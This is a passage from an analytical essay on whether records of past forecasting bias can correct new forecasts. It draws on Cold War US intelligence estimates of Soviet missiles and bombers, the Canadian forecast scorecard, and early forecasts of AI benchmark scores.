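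Smith identified three grave errors. The agencies had failed to foresee the change in Soviet policy after Stalin's death, the Eastern European uprisings of 1956 and the Soviet move into the Middle East in 1955. He also listed eight lesser errors. Four understated Soviet strength, including the missile date and an estimate of uranium-235 production that was too low by a factor of about four. Three overstated Soviet strength or economic success, including forecasts of heavy bomber production. The eighth was about a treaty with Austria. Without the missile date, there are three understatements and three overstatements.

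Smith found no correctable tendency that had repeatedly led the agencies into error. But he thought their most important errors, all political, came from resisting the idea that the Soviet bloc would change. These findings are compatible because analysts who know they expect too little change still don't know which change to expect. Smith pointed out that predicting an end to Soviet hostility after Stalin's death would have been a worse mistake than any they made. A bias record could include this tendency as a warning, but not as a correction like adding 10 points to Ames's forecasts.

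### Smith's case against an audit

By 1969 Smith had given up on a score. Smith's *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, written for a classified CIA journal, argues that a complete statistical audit is impossible and would be unfair even if it could be done.

His first objection was the amount of work. The agencies had produced 1,200 to 1,500 National Intelligence Estimates since 1950, containing at least 25,000 judgments. This objection is the easiest to answer, because a random sample of 400 judgments would give the share that were right to within about five percentage points, provided the errors were independent.

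Smith's more serious complaint was that most of the judgments were too easy. Even if 95% were right, he wrote, the score would mean no more than a major league baseball team's average against amateurs. Numerical probabilities only partly solve this problem. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An analyst who gives a 95% chance to each of 100 safe statements, 95 of which come true, gets 0.0475. That looks excellent, but anyone who knew only that 95% of such statements come true could get the same score, so it doesn't show that the analyst has any skill.

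Comparing the analyst with the overall frequency can overstate the analyst's skill, though, when the questions are easy. If half the statements are "the sun will rise tomorrow" and half are "the sun will not rise tomorrow", half come true, and an analyst who gets them all right appears highly skilled. A better test is to give the same questions to several forecasters, or to compare the analyst with a simple rule such as "nothing will change". Comparing the Soviet estimates with that rule would have been informative.

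Smith also objected that many judgments depend on a condition that never occurs. His colleagues encountered this problem in the CIA's *1967's Estimative Record* (1972), which reviewed the most important of that year's estimates with five years of hindsight. One estimate had predicted foreign reactions to three possible withdrawals of American forces from Europe, none of which took place. Another had predicted what would follow the death of Ethiopia's emperor, who was still alive when the review was written.

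A conditional forecast can't be scored if its condition never occurs. Numerical probabilities don't solve this, and criteria set in advance can only specify when a forecast is void. The conditional forecasts that do get tested are also an unrepresentative sample. A government is more likely to take an action if its analysts expect a mild reaction, so most of the tested forecasts will be forecasts of mild reactions, and their errors will mostly be cases where the reaction was worse than predicted. Many judgments about AI safety are also conditional, such as what a model could help someone do if its safeguards failed.

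Vague wording was another obstacle. In the agencies' usage, "probably" meant a chance of about 60 or 65%, while "possible" meant only that something was not out of the question. Smith wondered whether a 60% forecast that failed should count as 60% wrong. With enough such forecasts, one can instead compare the 60% with how often the events happened. Smith also asked how many more than 500 missiles there would have to be before an estimate of 500 was wrong. Recording the signed error, which is how far the estimate was above or below the actual number, avoids having to choose a cutoff.

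A number makes clear how likely an event is, but the event itself may still be vague. A 70% chance that a leader is "in serious trouble" is no easier to check than a claim that the leader "probably" is. Forecasters can fix that by setting criteria in advance, such as whether the leader will lose office by the end of the year. But a leader can be in serious trouble and survive, so the answer may not tell readers what they wanted to know. In the 1970s, officials kept a running score of one year's political estimates without solving this problem, and called the exercise futile. Half of the events never resolved, and many of the others happened in a slightly different way than predicted.

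Vague wording is hard to repair afterwards. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) had readers assign probabilities to the wording of intelligence reports. A commentary, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, points out that these probabilities were strongly correlated with the readers' own forecasts, so the readers may have been attributing their own opinions to the reports.

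Smith's last objection was that senior officials, in his view, judged all NIEs by the two or three that mattered most to them. The famous case was an estimate of 19 September 1962, which was full of hedges but left the impression that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put missiles in Cuba. American officials learned of the missiles the next month, and Robert Kennedy later wrote that the estimate had ruled them out "without reservation".

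A stated chance of, say, 20% would have made that claim harder to defend, though it would not have settled whether 20% was reasonable. This objection seems to me to support the opposite conclusion from the one Smith intended, because officials without a complete record can only judge by famous cases.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

An estimate can also alter the event it predicts. The CIA reviewers of the 1967 estimates said that in theory the best estimate is one that turns out wrong because policymakers believed the warning and prevented the danger. They thought this was rare, but the validity studies contain possible examples. The agencies had expected Brazil to move further to the left, and reviewers attributed its more moderate course partly to an American decision to send economic aid. Reviewers of the India estimates thought some predictions had failed because American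 policy changed after an NIE, and perhaps because of it.

The 1967 review describes a longer chain of effects. The agencies had estimated that by 1972 the Soviet Union could deploy missiles with several separately aimed warheads, accurate enough to destroy American missiles in their silos. The US government used this estimate to justify building missile defences around its silos. The reviewers thought those defences had probably helped persuade Soviet leaders to accept limits on missile defences. They admitted that nobody could document such effects, because both governments had many reasons for their actions.

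Warnings that lead to prevention make a good forecaster look alarmist. Suppose an agency issues ten warnings and correctly gives each an 80% chance of coming true. If the government ignores all ten, about eight of the events happen. If it acts on five and prevents those events, only about four of the ten happen. The average stated probability is still 80%, so the measured bias is +40 points, and a reader who corrected for it would start to ignore sound warnings. Conversely, an exaggerated estimate of a rival's arsenal can come to look accurate if it sets off an arms race and the rival builds enough weapons to match it.

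Stating forecasts as numerical probabilities doesn't help with this problem. Criteria set in advance could make each forecast conditional on unchanged policy, but the scorer would then have to discard the warnings that had the most effect. Scoring something that the policy response can't change is more promising. For example, an auditor of AI evaluations could have a second team test a preserved copy of the original model to see what it was able to do, without waiting to see whether the altered version caused harm. This would check the estimate of the model's abilities, but not the estimate of the harm.

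### How the choice of cases decides the verdict

Smith warned that a hostile critic could compile a long list of errors and a friendly one could answer with a long list of successes. He then demonstrated the problem himself in replying to Senator Thomas Dodd, who had told the Senate in August 1969 that the agencies underestimated the Soviet Union far more often than they overestimated it. Smith cited seven forecasts of important new weapons and concluded that when the forecast dates were wrong, they were usually too early.

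| Weapon | Forecast date | Actual date | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet medium bomber | 1952 | 1954 | Two years too early |
| Heavy bomber | No year given | 1954 | No date to score |
| Surface-to-air missile | 1955 | 1953 for a German-based design, 1958–59 for the next type | Two years too late, or at least three too early |
| Intercontinental missile | About 1963, or 1960 at the earliest | 1960 | About three years too late, or none |
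| Missile defence | 1963–66 | 1968 | Two to five years too early |
| New missile submarine | 1967–68 | 1968 | None |
| Missile with separately aimed warheads | 1970–75 | Unknown in 1969 | Unknown |

Only two of the seven dates are clearly too early. Whether two others are too early depends on which missile or which stated date counts. The submarine forecast gave the right date but too few missiles, 6 to 12, when the actual boat had 16 launch tubes. Smith acknowledged that his list proved nothing conclusive about NIEs as a whole, but it also doesn't establish his narrower point about dates.

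The same argument resumed in 1980 in *Strategic Review*, a defence journal. In *Debate Over U.S. Strategic Forecasts* (Aspin, 1980), Les Aspin, who chaired a congressional subcommittee on intelligence oversight, examined forecasts of eight Soviet weapons developments, from the first atomic bomb in 1949 to the more accurate missiles of the 1970s. He found overestimates, underestimates and at least two forecasts that were nearly correct, and called the record mixed. William T. Lee, a former CIA analyst, called it poor. He had already argued in *Understanding the Soviet military threat* (Lee, 1977) that the estimates were too low.

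An auditor could easily reach either verdict from the same history. Starting in 1962 and counting missiles would give the long run of underestimates that Wohlstetter found. Starting in the mid-1950s and including bombers, the supposed Soviet missile lead and missile defences would give large errors in both directions. The result also depends on what counts as one error, since a decade of low forecasts for one weapon counts at most once in a list of eight developments, while Wohlstetter counted every forecast separately.

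Aspin's article opens with two quotations that seem to contradict each other but could both be right. Daniel Graham, a retired general, said the agencies had underestimated the Soviet intercontinental missile force for a decade. George Kistiakowsky, a former presidential science adviser, said that over the previous twenty years the government's experts had usually overestimated the danger. Graham was discussing one weapon, while Kistiakowsky was discussing the threat in general over a longer period.

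The review of the 1967 estimates supports Halperin and Stone's complaint about counting only missiles and bombers. It found that NIEs had often underestimated the size of important Soviet forces but had overestimated how fast Soviet weapons technology would advance. A longer series on a single quantity, like the missile forecasts that the CIA reviewed in 1976 and 1989, gives reviewers less freedom to pick cases, though someone still has to choose the quantity.

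### The Canadian scorecard

The main evidence against Smith's pessimism comes from Canada. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. Alan Barnes directed the analysts' division and had assigned probabilities to its verbal terms, such as 90% for "almost certain". David Mandel, a behavioural scientist, joined him to do the statistics. Mandel explained in *Policy Options* that the division recorded the numbers internally but left them out of the reports it sent to readers.

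The initial sample contained 3,881 judgments. About a quarter explained events rather than predicting them, and another 15% were conditional. That left 2,315 unconditional forecasts, of which 1,943 had numerical probabilities. The outcome was clear for 1,562 of those, and excluding 48 for incomplete data or team authorship left 1,514.

Two experts from outside the division judged the outcomes. Each scored a separate set of forecasts, and both scored the same 50 as a check. They agreed on 90% of those 50, which is decent but may not be enough for forecasts this accurate. Only 6% of the final forecasts were on the wrong side of 50%, so scoring errors could be as common as forecasting errors. The disagreements may have been mostly in the ambiguous cases that the main analysis excluded, which would make the problem smaller.

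The forecasts did very well on discrimination, which means telling events that will happen from events that won't. For one event that happened and one that didn't, both picked at random, there was about a 94% chance that the analysts had given the higher probability to the one that happened. The Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for a forecaster who always gave the overall frequency as the probability.

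Smith would have asked whether the questions were easy. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, tested this on a larger set of forecasts that used verbal probabilities. The reports' key judgments were as accurate as their other forecasts, and near-certain forecasts were worse than the others at distinguishing events that happened from events that didn't. Both results count against the idea that easy questions explain the accuracy, but they don't rule it out, because nobody else answered the same questions. Mandel and Barnes could not score 1,609 of the 3,622 forecasts because the wording was too vague.

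The main flaw in the 2014 set was underconfidence. Events that the analysts thought likely happened even more often than they said, and events they thought unlikely happened even less often. On average the probabilities were 7.6 percentage points too close to the middle, and the problem was worse for difficult or important questions. Mandel and Barnes corrected it with a formula that moves a probability f away from 50%:

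corrected probability = f^a ÷ (f^a + (1 − f)^a)

With a = 2.2, the value that worked best, the correction turns a forecast of 75% into about 92%. It cut the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. Rounding the corrected forecasts to the division's own scale left a gap of 4.6 points.

These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Mandel and Barnes tested the correction on the forecasts it came from, as in Ames's case. They warn against applying it to other organisations, and against correcting forecasts for readers who already make their own adjustment. The rounded version also turns every 90% forecast into 100%, which presents the event as certain.

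The more important limitation for a bias record is that underconfidence isn't a lean in one direction. The analysts' average stated probability was within one percentage point of the share of events that happened, so by that measure they had almost no bias. But the average can hide a lean, because some questions asked whether an event would happen and others whether it would not. An analyst who exaggerates the danger of war will give too high a probability to "war will begin" and too low a probability to "the truce will hold", and the errors will cancel. To find a lean, the scorer has to word every question so that yes means the same thing, such as more danger or faster progress.

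The Canadian work has continued for about a decade. Mandel and Irwin (2021) reviewed it in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* and found that readers lose substantial accuracy if they interpret the verbal terms themselves. They recommend that agencies publish numbers and keep score, which most still don't do.

### What an audit needs

An auditor should fix the questions before anyone knows the answers. Each question needs a date, a source for the outcome, a direction and a statement of what would make it void. The US intelligence community's forecasting tournaments of 2011 to 2015 show that this is practical on a large scale. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes how five university groups forecast hundreds of outcomes under the same scoring rule. They all answered the same questions, so no group could win by choosing easier ones.

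The people who judge the outcomes should be independent of the source and ideally should not see the forecasts. At least two should score each question separately, and their rate of disagreement should be published. An organisation that already audits AI companies could do this, but it would still need criteria set in advance. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* reports an outside audit of 40 breakthroughs predicted by MIT's *Technology Review*, in which only four passed $10 billion in sales. A lower threshold or a longer wait might have given a more favourable result, and readers cannot tell which test the magazine would have accepted in advance.

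The record should also include every forecast, even those that could not be scored. The Canadian study set aside 381 numerical forecasts because their outcomes were ambiguous. Of the remaining 1,514, 94% were on the right side of 50%. A friendly scorer could have raised that figure to about 95% by counting all the ambiguous forecasts as right, and a hostile scorer could have lowered it to about 75% by counting them all as wrong.

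## Whether past bias predicts future bias: US estimates of Soviet missiles

Even a complete and impartially scored record is useful only if the next estimate errs in the same direction as the earlier ones. US estimates of Soviet strategic forces are the best long test of this third premise. The intelligence agencies forecast much the same forces nearly every year from the mid-1950s to 1991, and they could eventually count what the Soviet Union had built. Their errors leaned one way for years at a time, but the agencies switched from overestimating long-range forces to underestimating them in the early 1960s, and back to overestimating them in the 1970s. After each switch, a reader who corrected for the previous bias would have been further from the truth than one who made no correction.

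### Thirty years of estimates

In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, Raymond Garthoff, a former State Department official, compared the declassified NIEs with later counts. The table uses his figures. Its last column divides each forecast's highest number by the outcome, so a value below 1 means even the highest number was too low.

| Date of estimate | Forecast | Outcome | Highest forecast ÷ outcome |
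|---|---|---|---|
| 1955–57 | 700–800 heavy bombers | Never more than 150, plus 50 tankers | 5.3 |
| December 1957 | Up to 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961 | 4 | 125 |
| 1960 | 250 medium- and intermediate-range missiles by mid-1961, then no more | 709 by 1964 | 0.35 |
| June 1961 | Up to 400 intercontinental missiles by mid-1964 | 209 | 1.9 |
| October 1963 | 400–700 by 1969 | 858 | 0.82 |
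| October 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 | 0.51 |
| October 1965 | 500–1,000 by mid-1975 | 1,601 | 0.62 |
| October 1966 | 800–1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 | 0.75 |
| 1970–77 | A range of warhead totals each year | Within the range | |
| 1978–85 | A range of warhead totals each year | Below the lowest figure every year | Above 1 |

The heavy bomber forecasts set off the "bomber gap", a public alarm that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States. The agencies knew little about Soviet aircraft production and relied on assumptions about what Soviet planners would want. By 1958, photographs from the U-2 spy plane and a closer CIA study of the factories had ended the alarm.

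The "missile gap" replaced it. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. By December the agencies were projecting up to 500 Soviet missiles by mid-1961.

According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the agencies behind that figure were projecting how many missiles the Soviet Union *could* deploy, not how many it probably would, and the Defense Department introduced a probable figure only in January 1960. This distinction explains some of the error but not the tendency to overestimate. In early 1960 the CIA predicted 36 missiles by the end of the year, based on an orderly rate of production, but the Soviet Union deployed two.

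Satellite photographs settled the matter in 1961, and the agencies cut their projections sharply. From 1963 their long-range forecasts were too low. The agencies counted the existing launchers correctly and forecast the next year or two well, but they kept expecting the build-up to stop. In 1964 they forecast 400 to 700 launchers for 1970, the same range they had forecast a year earlier for 1969. The Soviet Union had nearly 700 by mid-1967. An auditor who pooled the short-range and long-range forecasts of those years would have found a much smaller bias than in the long-range forecasts alone, which were the ones that mattered for planning.

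The outcomes in the table are also somewhat uncertain. Garthoff's 1,601 is the level at which the 1972 SALT arms agreement held the Soviet force. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, uses Soviet archives to give lower numbers of 1,264 intercontinental missiles in 1975 and 1,416 in 1976, leaving out the oldest types. The forecasts of 1965 and 1966 were too low by either count, but the size of the error depends on which count the auditor uses.

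### The reviews of 1976 and 1989

At the time, readers of the estimates asked for something like a bias record. In November 1969 the Director of Central Intelligence sent senior officials a questionnaire about how to make the military estimates more useful. Pulcini's *Breaking the ONE* reports that the Secretary of Defense, Melvin Laird, wanted each estimate compared with previous ones, so that policymakers would know where the agencies had estimated too high or too low.

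The CIA carried out two such comparisons. In *The Track Record in Strategic Estimating* (1976), Robert Hewitt, John Ashton and John Milligan reviewed the previous ten years of estimates and found that the agencies had failed to foresee the scale of the Soviet intercontinental missile build-up. They thought the analysts had been too impressed by how hard it would be for the Soviet Union to catch up with the United States, and had underestimated the political and military pressure in Moscow to keep building.

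The three reviewers also found an overestimate, of the kind that Nitze recalled from the early 1960s. The agencies had expected the Soviet Union to deploy anti-missile defences well beyond Moscow, which it never did. They made this mistake partly because the Soviet Union had deployed expensive defensive systems with serious weaknesses before, and analysts thought it might well do so again.

The 1976 reviewers saw no problem with the force-level forecasts from the previous few years, and thought the 1972 agreement had made forecasting easier.

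Thirteen years later the CIA judged some of the same estimates more harshly. In 1975 the agencies had predicted that over 90% of Soviet missiles and bombers would be replaced with new ones by 1985, but the actual figure was below 60%. According to *Intelligence Forecasts of Soviet Intercontinental Attack Forces* (1989), every annual estimate from 1974 to 1986 substantially overstated the pace of modernisation in all its projections, including those meant to show a low level of Soviet effort.

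The two reviews don't contradict each other, since the first was about the number of launchers and the second about how fast the Soviet Union replaced the missiles in them. The 1976 reviewers could not have seen the error that the second review found, because the forecasts of 1974 and 1975 covered the next ten years and almost none of that time had passed. The 1976 review therefore documented an underestimate just as the agencies were beginning a long run of overestimates.

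The record of individual weapons is better evidence than the 13 ten-year forecasts, which overlap and so are not independent tests. The agencies predicted when 17 new systems would enter service, and the 1989 reviewers found that ten of these dates were too early, six were accurate and one was too late. If early and late misses were equally likely, at least ten of the 11 misses would be early only about once in 170 times. The weapons were not fully independent, since arms control slowed several of them at once, but their technical problems were at least partly separate.

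CIA analysts had noticed the overestimation by 1982. Each weapon forecast looked reasonable on its own, but together they would have required a massive and very unlikely increase in Soviet military spending. The analysts knew that the total was too high but not which programmes they had overestimated. By 1986 they had partly solved the problem with a method that ran thousands of simulations with uncertain values for each weapon and gave a more plausible total. Douglas MacEachin, who ran the CIA's office of Soviet analysis, proposed a footnote to that year's estimate to explain the problem.

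MacEachin's memorandum is dated 22 April 1986, and the agencies approved the estimate two days later without the footnote. The CIA's *Soviet Forces and Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict Through the Mid-1990s* (1986) opens with the judgment that the Soviet Union would replace nearly all its existing intercontinental forces by the mid-1990s. Readers would have benefited from knowing that the agencies had been making similar, incorrect predictions for over a decade.

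The 1989 reviewers recommended making such evaluations part of the annual estimate, and comparing each new projection with all those of the past ten years. Comparing it only with the previous year's can hide a trend. For example, in 1972 the agencies expected a new heavy bomber in 1978. They repeatedly postponed the expected date, and the bomber appeared in 1988. A reader who saw only the latest postponement would have thought the forecasts were a little early, although the 1972 forecast was ten years early.

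### What one overall figure would have hidden

Wohlstetter noticed that American errors on long-range and shorter-range missiles could cancel out. In the June 1961 estimate, for example, the agencies allowed for up to 400 Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1964, and expected the medium- and intermediate-range force to level off at no more than 300. By mid-1964 the Soviet Union had 209 intercontinental missiles and 709 shorter-range ones. The intercontinental figure was nearly double the actual number and the shorter-range figure was less than half, but the total was only 24% too low.

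The errors in the mid-1950s bomber forecasts cancel more completely. The agencies expected 700 to 800 heavy bombers and about 700 medium ones. The Soviet Union built at most 150 heavy bombers for attack, but by 1960 it had more than 1,400 medium ones. The forecast and actual totals nearly match, partly by luck, since they mix outcomes from different years. For both bombers and missiles, though, the errors probably cancelled because they had a common source. American analysts assumed that Soviet planners cared most about reaching the United States, so they expected too much Soviet effort to go into long-range weapons and too little into weapons aimed at Europe and Asia.

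Anyone who relied on an overall figure would have missed that the United States faced far fewer missiles than its leaders feared, and that its European allies faced more than twice as many as the agencies had predicted.

The warhead forecasts of the mid-1970s contained a similar pair of offsetting errors. The agencies expected submarine missiles to carry about half as many warheads as they eventually did, and new missiles with multiple warheads to arrive much faster than they did. The forecast totals were about right, which the 1989 reviewers called fortuitous. If one error shrinks, the errors no longer offset each other, and a record of only the totals gives no warning of this. Such a change may partly explain why the warhead forecasts were too high from 1978 onward.

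### Carrying the correction forward

Suppose a reader in 1978 wanted to use the record of the 1960s to correct new forecasts. In Wohlstetter's audit, the midpoint forecasts of intercontinental missiles averaged 0.67 of the actual number. The obvious correction is to divide new forecasts by 0.67, which raises them by about half.

But by 1978 the warhead forecasts were already too high. If a forecast is 20% above the truth, raising it by about half puts it about 80% above, nearly quadrupling the error. Podvig cites intelligence projections of as many as 14,000 warheads on Soviet intercontinental missiles by the mid-1980s. His archival table implies roughly 6,000 in 1985. Applying the correction would have raised the projection to about 21,000.

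Correcting for past bias would also have misled a reader in October 1964. The estimate of June 1961 had allowed for up to 400 Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1964, and the Soviet Union had 209. Reducing the new estimate by the same proportion would have lowered its upper figure from 700 to about 370, but the actual number turned out to be 1,371.

In between, the correction would have worked well briefly. The midpoint of the 1966 forecast for 1976 was 1,000 missiles. Dividing by 0.67 gives about 1,490, which is much closer to the outcome, whether that was 1,601 or 1,416. For the forecast made two years later, the correction would have made the estimate worse. The midpoint of the 1968 forecast for 1978 was 1,300, and the correction raises it to 1,940, but the archives show 1,416. Nobody in 1966 could have used Wohlstetter's figure anyway, because he published it in 1974. He also took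 it from the Secretaries' statements to Congress, not from the NIEs.

A record of past bias can improve later forecasts only if the bias lasts longer than it takes to discover. The missile gap forecasts lasted less than four years, and for nearly all that time the agencies could not count Soviet missiles, so they would have had no measured bias to publish. The underestimates ran from 1963 to 1968. The estimates of 1963 and 1964 had forecast at most 700 launchers for 1969 and 1970, and the Soviet force did not come close to that number until mid-1967, so perhaps two estimates could have benefited from a record. The modernisation error lasted at least 13 years, and analysts knew about it for the last four or five.

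That last case is the best evidence in the series for the third premise. In 1985 the agencies projected that the Soviet Union would replace virtually its entire intercontinental missile force within ten years. A reader who scaled this down by the error in the 1975 forecast would have expected it to replace about two thirds. By early 1989, with more than a third of the period gone, only about 10% of the force was new. The correction would have been too small but in the right direction.

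The three cases suggest that a record of past bias is most useful for forecasts that resolve quickly, because the errors become visible while the same people are still using the same methods. A record should therefore help more with forecasts of next year's benchmark scores than with estimates of an arsenal a decade ahead.

### Launchers, warheads and the choice of reference class

A defender of bias records would say that the reader in 1978 misused the record. Wohlstetter's figure came from forecasts of how many missile launchers the Soviet Union would build. By 1978 a treaty limited launchers, and the uncertainty was about how many warheads each missile would carry and how fast missiles would be replaced, which belong to different reference classes from launcher counts. Applying the launcher correction to the 1975 modernisation forecast would have given the absurd prediction that the Soviet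 Union would replace about 135% of its force.

This objection is sound, but it also means that the record would not have warned readers in 1978 of the bias that was developing. A careful reader would have found that the launcher record no longer applied, that the actual warhead totals had so far stayed within the forecast ranges, and that the modernisation forecasts were too recent to score. The correct response would have been to make no adjustment, so the record would have done no harm.

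The right reference class is also easier to see now than it was then. Treating "Soviet strategic strength" as a single subject would have been understandable in 1978, because warheads sit on launchers, the same agencies forecast both, and both forecasts were supposed to measure the same threat. The 1976 reviewers described a similar mistake by professional analysts, who expected widespread missile defences because they reasoned from Soviet behaviour on air defences.

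One could instead group the forecasts by who made them. Air Force intelligence usually gave the highest estimates of any agency. In June 1961 it projected up to 1,450 intercontinental missiles by mid-1966, which the Soviet Union did not reach until 1971. In 1964 it again dissented with a higher estimate than the other agencies, 600 to 900 by 1970, but this was too low, as were the others' estimates. So a reader could have predicted with some confidence that the Air Force's figure would be higher than the CIA's, but not that it would be higher than the actual number. Differences between sources may well be more stable than the bias of any one source.

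Past bias can predict future bias very well when the reference class is narrow. The usual measure of a missile's accuracy is the distance from the target within which half its warheads land, so a smaller number means a more dangerous weapon. After 1976, US estimates generally put this distance at about 400 metres for the first Soviet missiles with separately aimed warheads, but Podvig's archival figures are 650 to 700 metres. For the improved versions, first tested in 1977, the US estimate was 220 to 280 metres. Scaling that up by the earlier error gives about 370 to 470 metres, and the archival figures are 350 to 430.

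US intelligence made nearly the same error twice when it estimated the accuracy of successive versions of the same Soviet missiles. The outside world learned the true figures only after the Soviet archives opened. In the meantime, the overestimates fed fears of a "window of vulnerability", a period in which a Soviet first strike might destroy most American land-based missiles. Podvig calculates that by 1991 the Soviet Union had barely reached the capability that US intelligence had credited it with a decade earlier.

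The recorded direction of an error can also change long after the event, as it did for these accuracy estimates. Garthoff, writing before Podvig, concluded that the agencies had tended to underestimate Soviet accuracy in the early 1970s and to overestimate it from 1977 to 1980. The 1976 reviewers thought that, "if the current estimates are correct", the agencies had expected high accuracy too soon. The archives suggest that the agencies overestimated accuracy from the start, at least for the first missiles with separately aimed warheads.

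### Why the direction changed

The evidence improved first. During the missile gap the agencies had no reliable count of Soviet missiles, and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was boasting that his factories turned them out like sausages. Analysts who couldn't rule out a large force assumed one to be safe. Satellite photographs removed that reason to guess high, but they showed so few missiles that the agencies overreacted. According to the 1989 review, the agencies scaled back their projections when the Soviet Union had largely finished deploying medium-range missiles and had solved the technical problems with its early long-range ones. It was then ready to build the long-range missiles that the agencies had stopped expecting.

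The agencies also changed their theory of what Soviet leaders wanted. In the mid-1960s they shared the belief, which Wohlstetter criticised, that the Soviet Union wanted only a minimum deterrent. By 1969 they thought it would accept nothing less than rough parity, and by 1973 that it would seek a margin of superiority if it could. The later view described the build-up of the 1960s more accurately, but it made continued rapid growth seem natural when growth was slowing. In 1982 CIA analysts found that Soviet military spending had grown by about 2% a year since 1976, not the 4 to 5% they had believed, and that weapons procurement had hardly grown at all.

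Arms control then moved the uncertainty from launchers to warheads. The 1972 agreement limited launchers, so the agencies forecast launcher numbers accurately for the rest of the decade. The agreement did not limit warheads in the same way, and both countries put more of them on each missile. When the United States failed to ratify a second treaty, signed in 1979, the agencies assumed its limits would not hold and raised the upper end of their warhead forecasts much further.

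Finally, the analysts used the build-up of the late 1960s to predict how fast the Soviet Union would deploy new weapons, but Soviet deployment never approached that rate again. The agencies had underestimated that build-up, the fastest growth in the series, while it was happening. Criticism of their earlier underestimates may also have pushed their later forecasts up, but this method would have produced overestimates without it.

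### Causes or directions

If the direction of a bias is so unstable, it might be better to record its causes. The most persistent cause in this series was the assumption that Soviet planners shared American priorities. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) traces predictions that the Soviet Union would produce 500 missiles a year to extrapolations from American industry. In 1954, analysts expected Soviet bombers to refuel in the air and predicted that the Soviet air force would have 850 tanker aircraft by 1959, although it had no experience of aerial refuelling. It never acquired more than about 70.

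The habit persisted each time the direction of the errors changed. In 1963 the agencies admitted that they struggled to understand why the Soviet Union gave such priority to weapons for use around its borders. In the 1970s Air Force analysts treated a new medium bomber as a threat to the United States, but the Soviet Union eventually deployed it for missions closer to home. Soviet air defences also puzzled American analysts because they were so ineffective against American strategic bombers, but Soviet planners had many other aircraft to worry about, including those of nearby NATO countries. Some American estimators wrongly concluded that one air defence missile must be meant to shoot down ballistic missiles.

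A reader who knew about this habit could have asked whether each new estimate made sense from the Soviet point of view. Knowing the cause of a bias can also help a reader decide when to stop correcting for it. The missile gap estimates were too high partly because nobody could count the missiles, so a reader who knew this would have stopped lowering the agencies' estimates once satellite photographs arrived. Someone who knew only that past estimates had been too high would have kept lowering new ones and forecast badly in 1964.

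But knowing the cause of a past bias often doesn't show which way to adjust a new estimate. Assuming that Soviet planners thought like Americans led to overestimates of tankers and underestimates of medium-range missiles. In the 1960s, the same assumption could have supported either a high or a low estimate of intercontinental missiles. The theory of minimum deterrence pointed to a small Soviet force. But the United States was building more than 1,000 missiles, and Garthoff argues this should have suggested that the Soviet Union would want a similar number.

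People also disagree more about causes than about counts. Garthoff thinks the agencies misread the Soviet Union by neglecting its concern with nearby threats. Hawkish critics, including the outside panel known as Team B, thought the agencies misread it by assuming its leaders shared American ideas about deterrence. Both think the agencies projected American thinking onto the Soviet Union, but Garthoff's explanation implies a less threatening country than Team B's does. An auditor can establish that the Soviet Union had 1,371 missiles in 1970, but that count doesn't settle the dispute over why the agencies misread the country.

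The 1976 review is the strongest evidence against relying on the causes of past errors to correct new estimates. It gave the direction of the error and attributed it to the agencies underestimating the pressure in Moscow to keep building. This explanation was probably right for the 1960s, but a reader who applied it in 1978 would have raised the estimates, which is the same mistake as dividing them by 0.67.

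The most useful causes of bias to identify would have been flaws in method that someone could check without knowing what Soviet leaders wanted. In 1978, an outsider could have asked what deployment rate the analysts were assuming and compared it with the previous five years, or added up the cost of all the forecast weapons and compared the total with a plausible Soviet budget. CIA analysts recognised the budget problem in 1982. From it they could tell the direction of the error and had reason to expect it to continue until the method changed.

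## The record of AI capability forecasts

The missile estimates cover more than thirty years, while organised forecasting of AI progress is about five years old. Enough of those forecasts now have outcomes for a rough record of their bias. Forecasts of test scores were far too low in 2021 and 2022 but closer for 2025, and forecasts of how much AI would help people in practice were too high in two randomised trials. Correcting every forecast of AI progress upward would therefore have made some of them less accurate.

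### Benchmark scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks for each June from 2022 to 2025. Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Outcome | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% | −37.6 |
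| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | 67.5% | −10.4 |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% | −2.3 |
| Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% | +3.8 |

The mean signed error was −11.6 points, but only −3.0 without MATH. The MATH error also depended on timing. The 50.3% result came out on the day the question closed, and the previous best was about 7%, so a day earlier the forecast of 12.7% would have been an overestimate of nearly 6 points. The forecasters were still badly wrong, since they had given a score that high almost no chance, but when scores jump like this, a yearly record can show either an overestimate or an underestimate.

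A year later some groups had improved and others hadn't. In *AI Forecasting*, Steinhardt (2023) compared several sets of forecasts for the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. Steinhardt's own forecasts were slightly too high on MATH and too low on MMLU. Users of the public forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better. The Hypermind forecasters again put MMLU far too low. Superforecasters in a separate tournament had at first estimated only a 5% chance that the best MATH score would pass 55% by 2024, but it was already 69.6% in June 2023. Steinhardt ranked them below the AI experts, though two benchmarks are weak evidence for a ranking.

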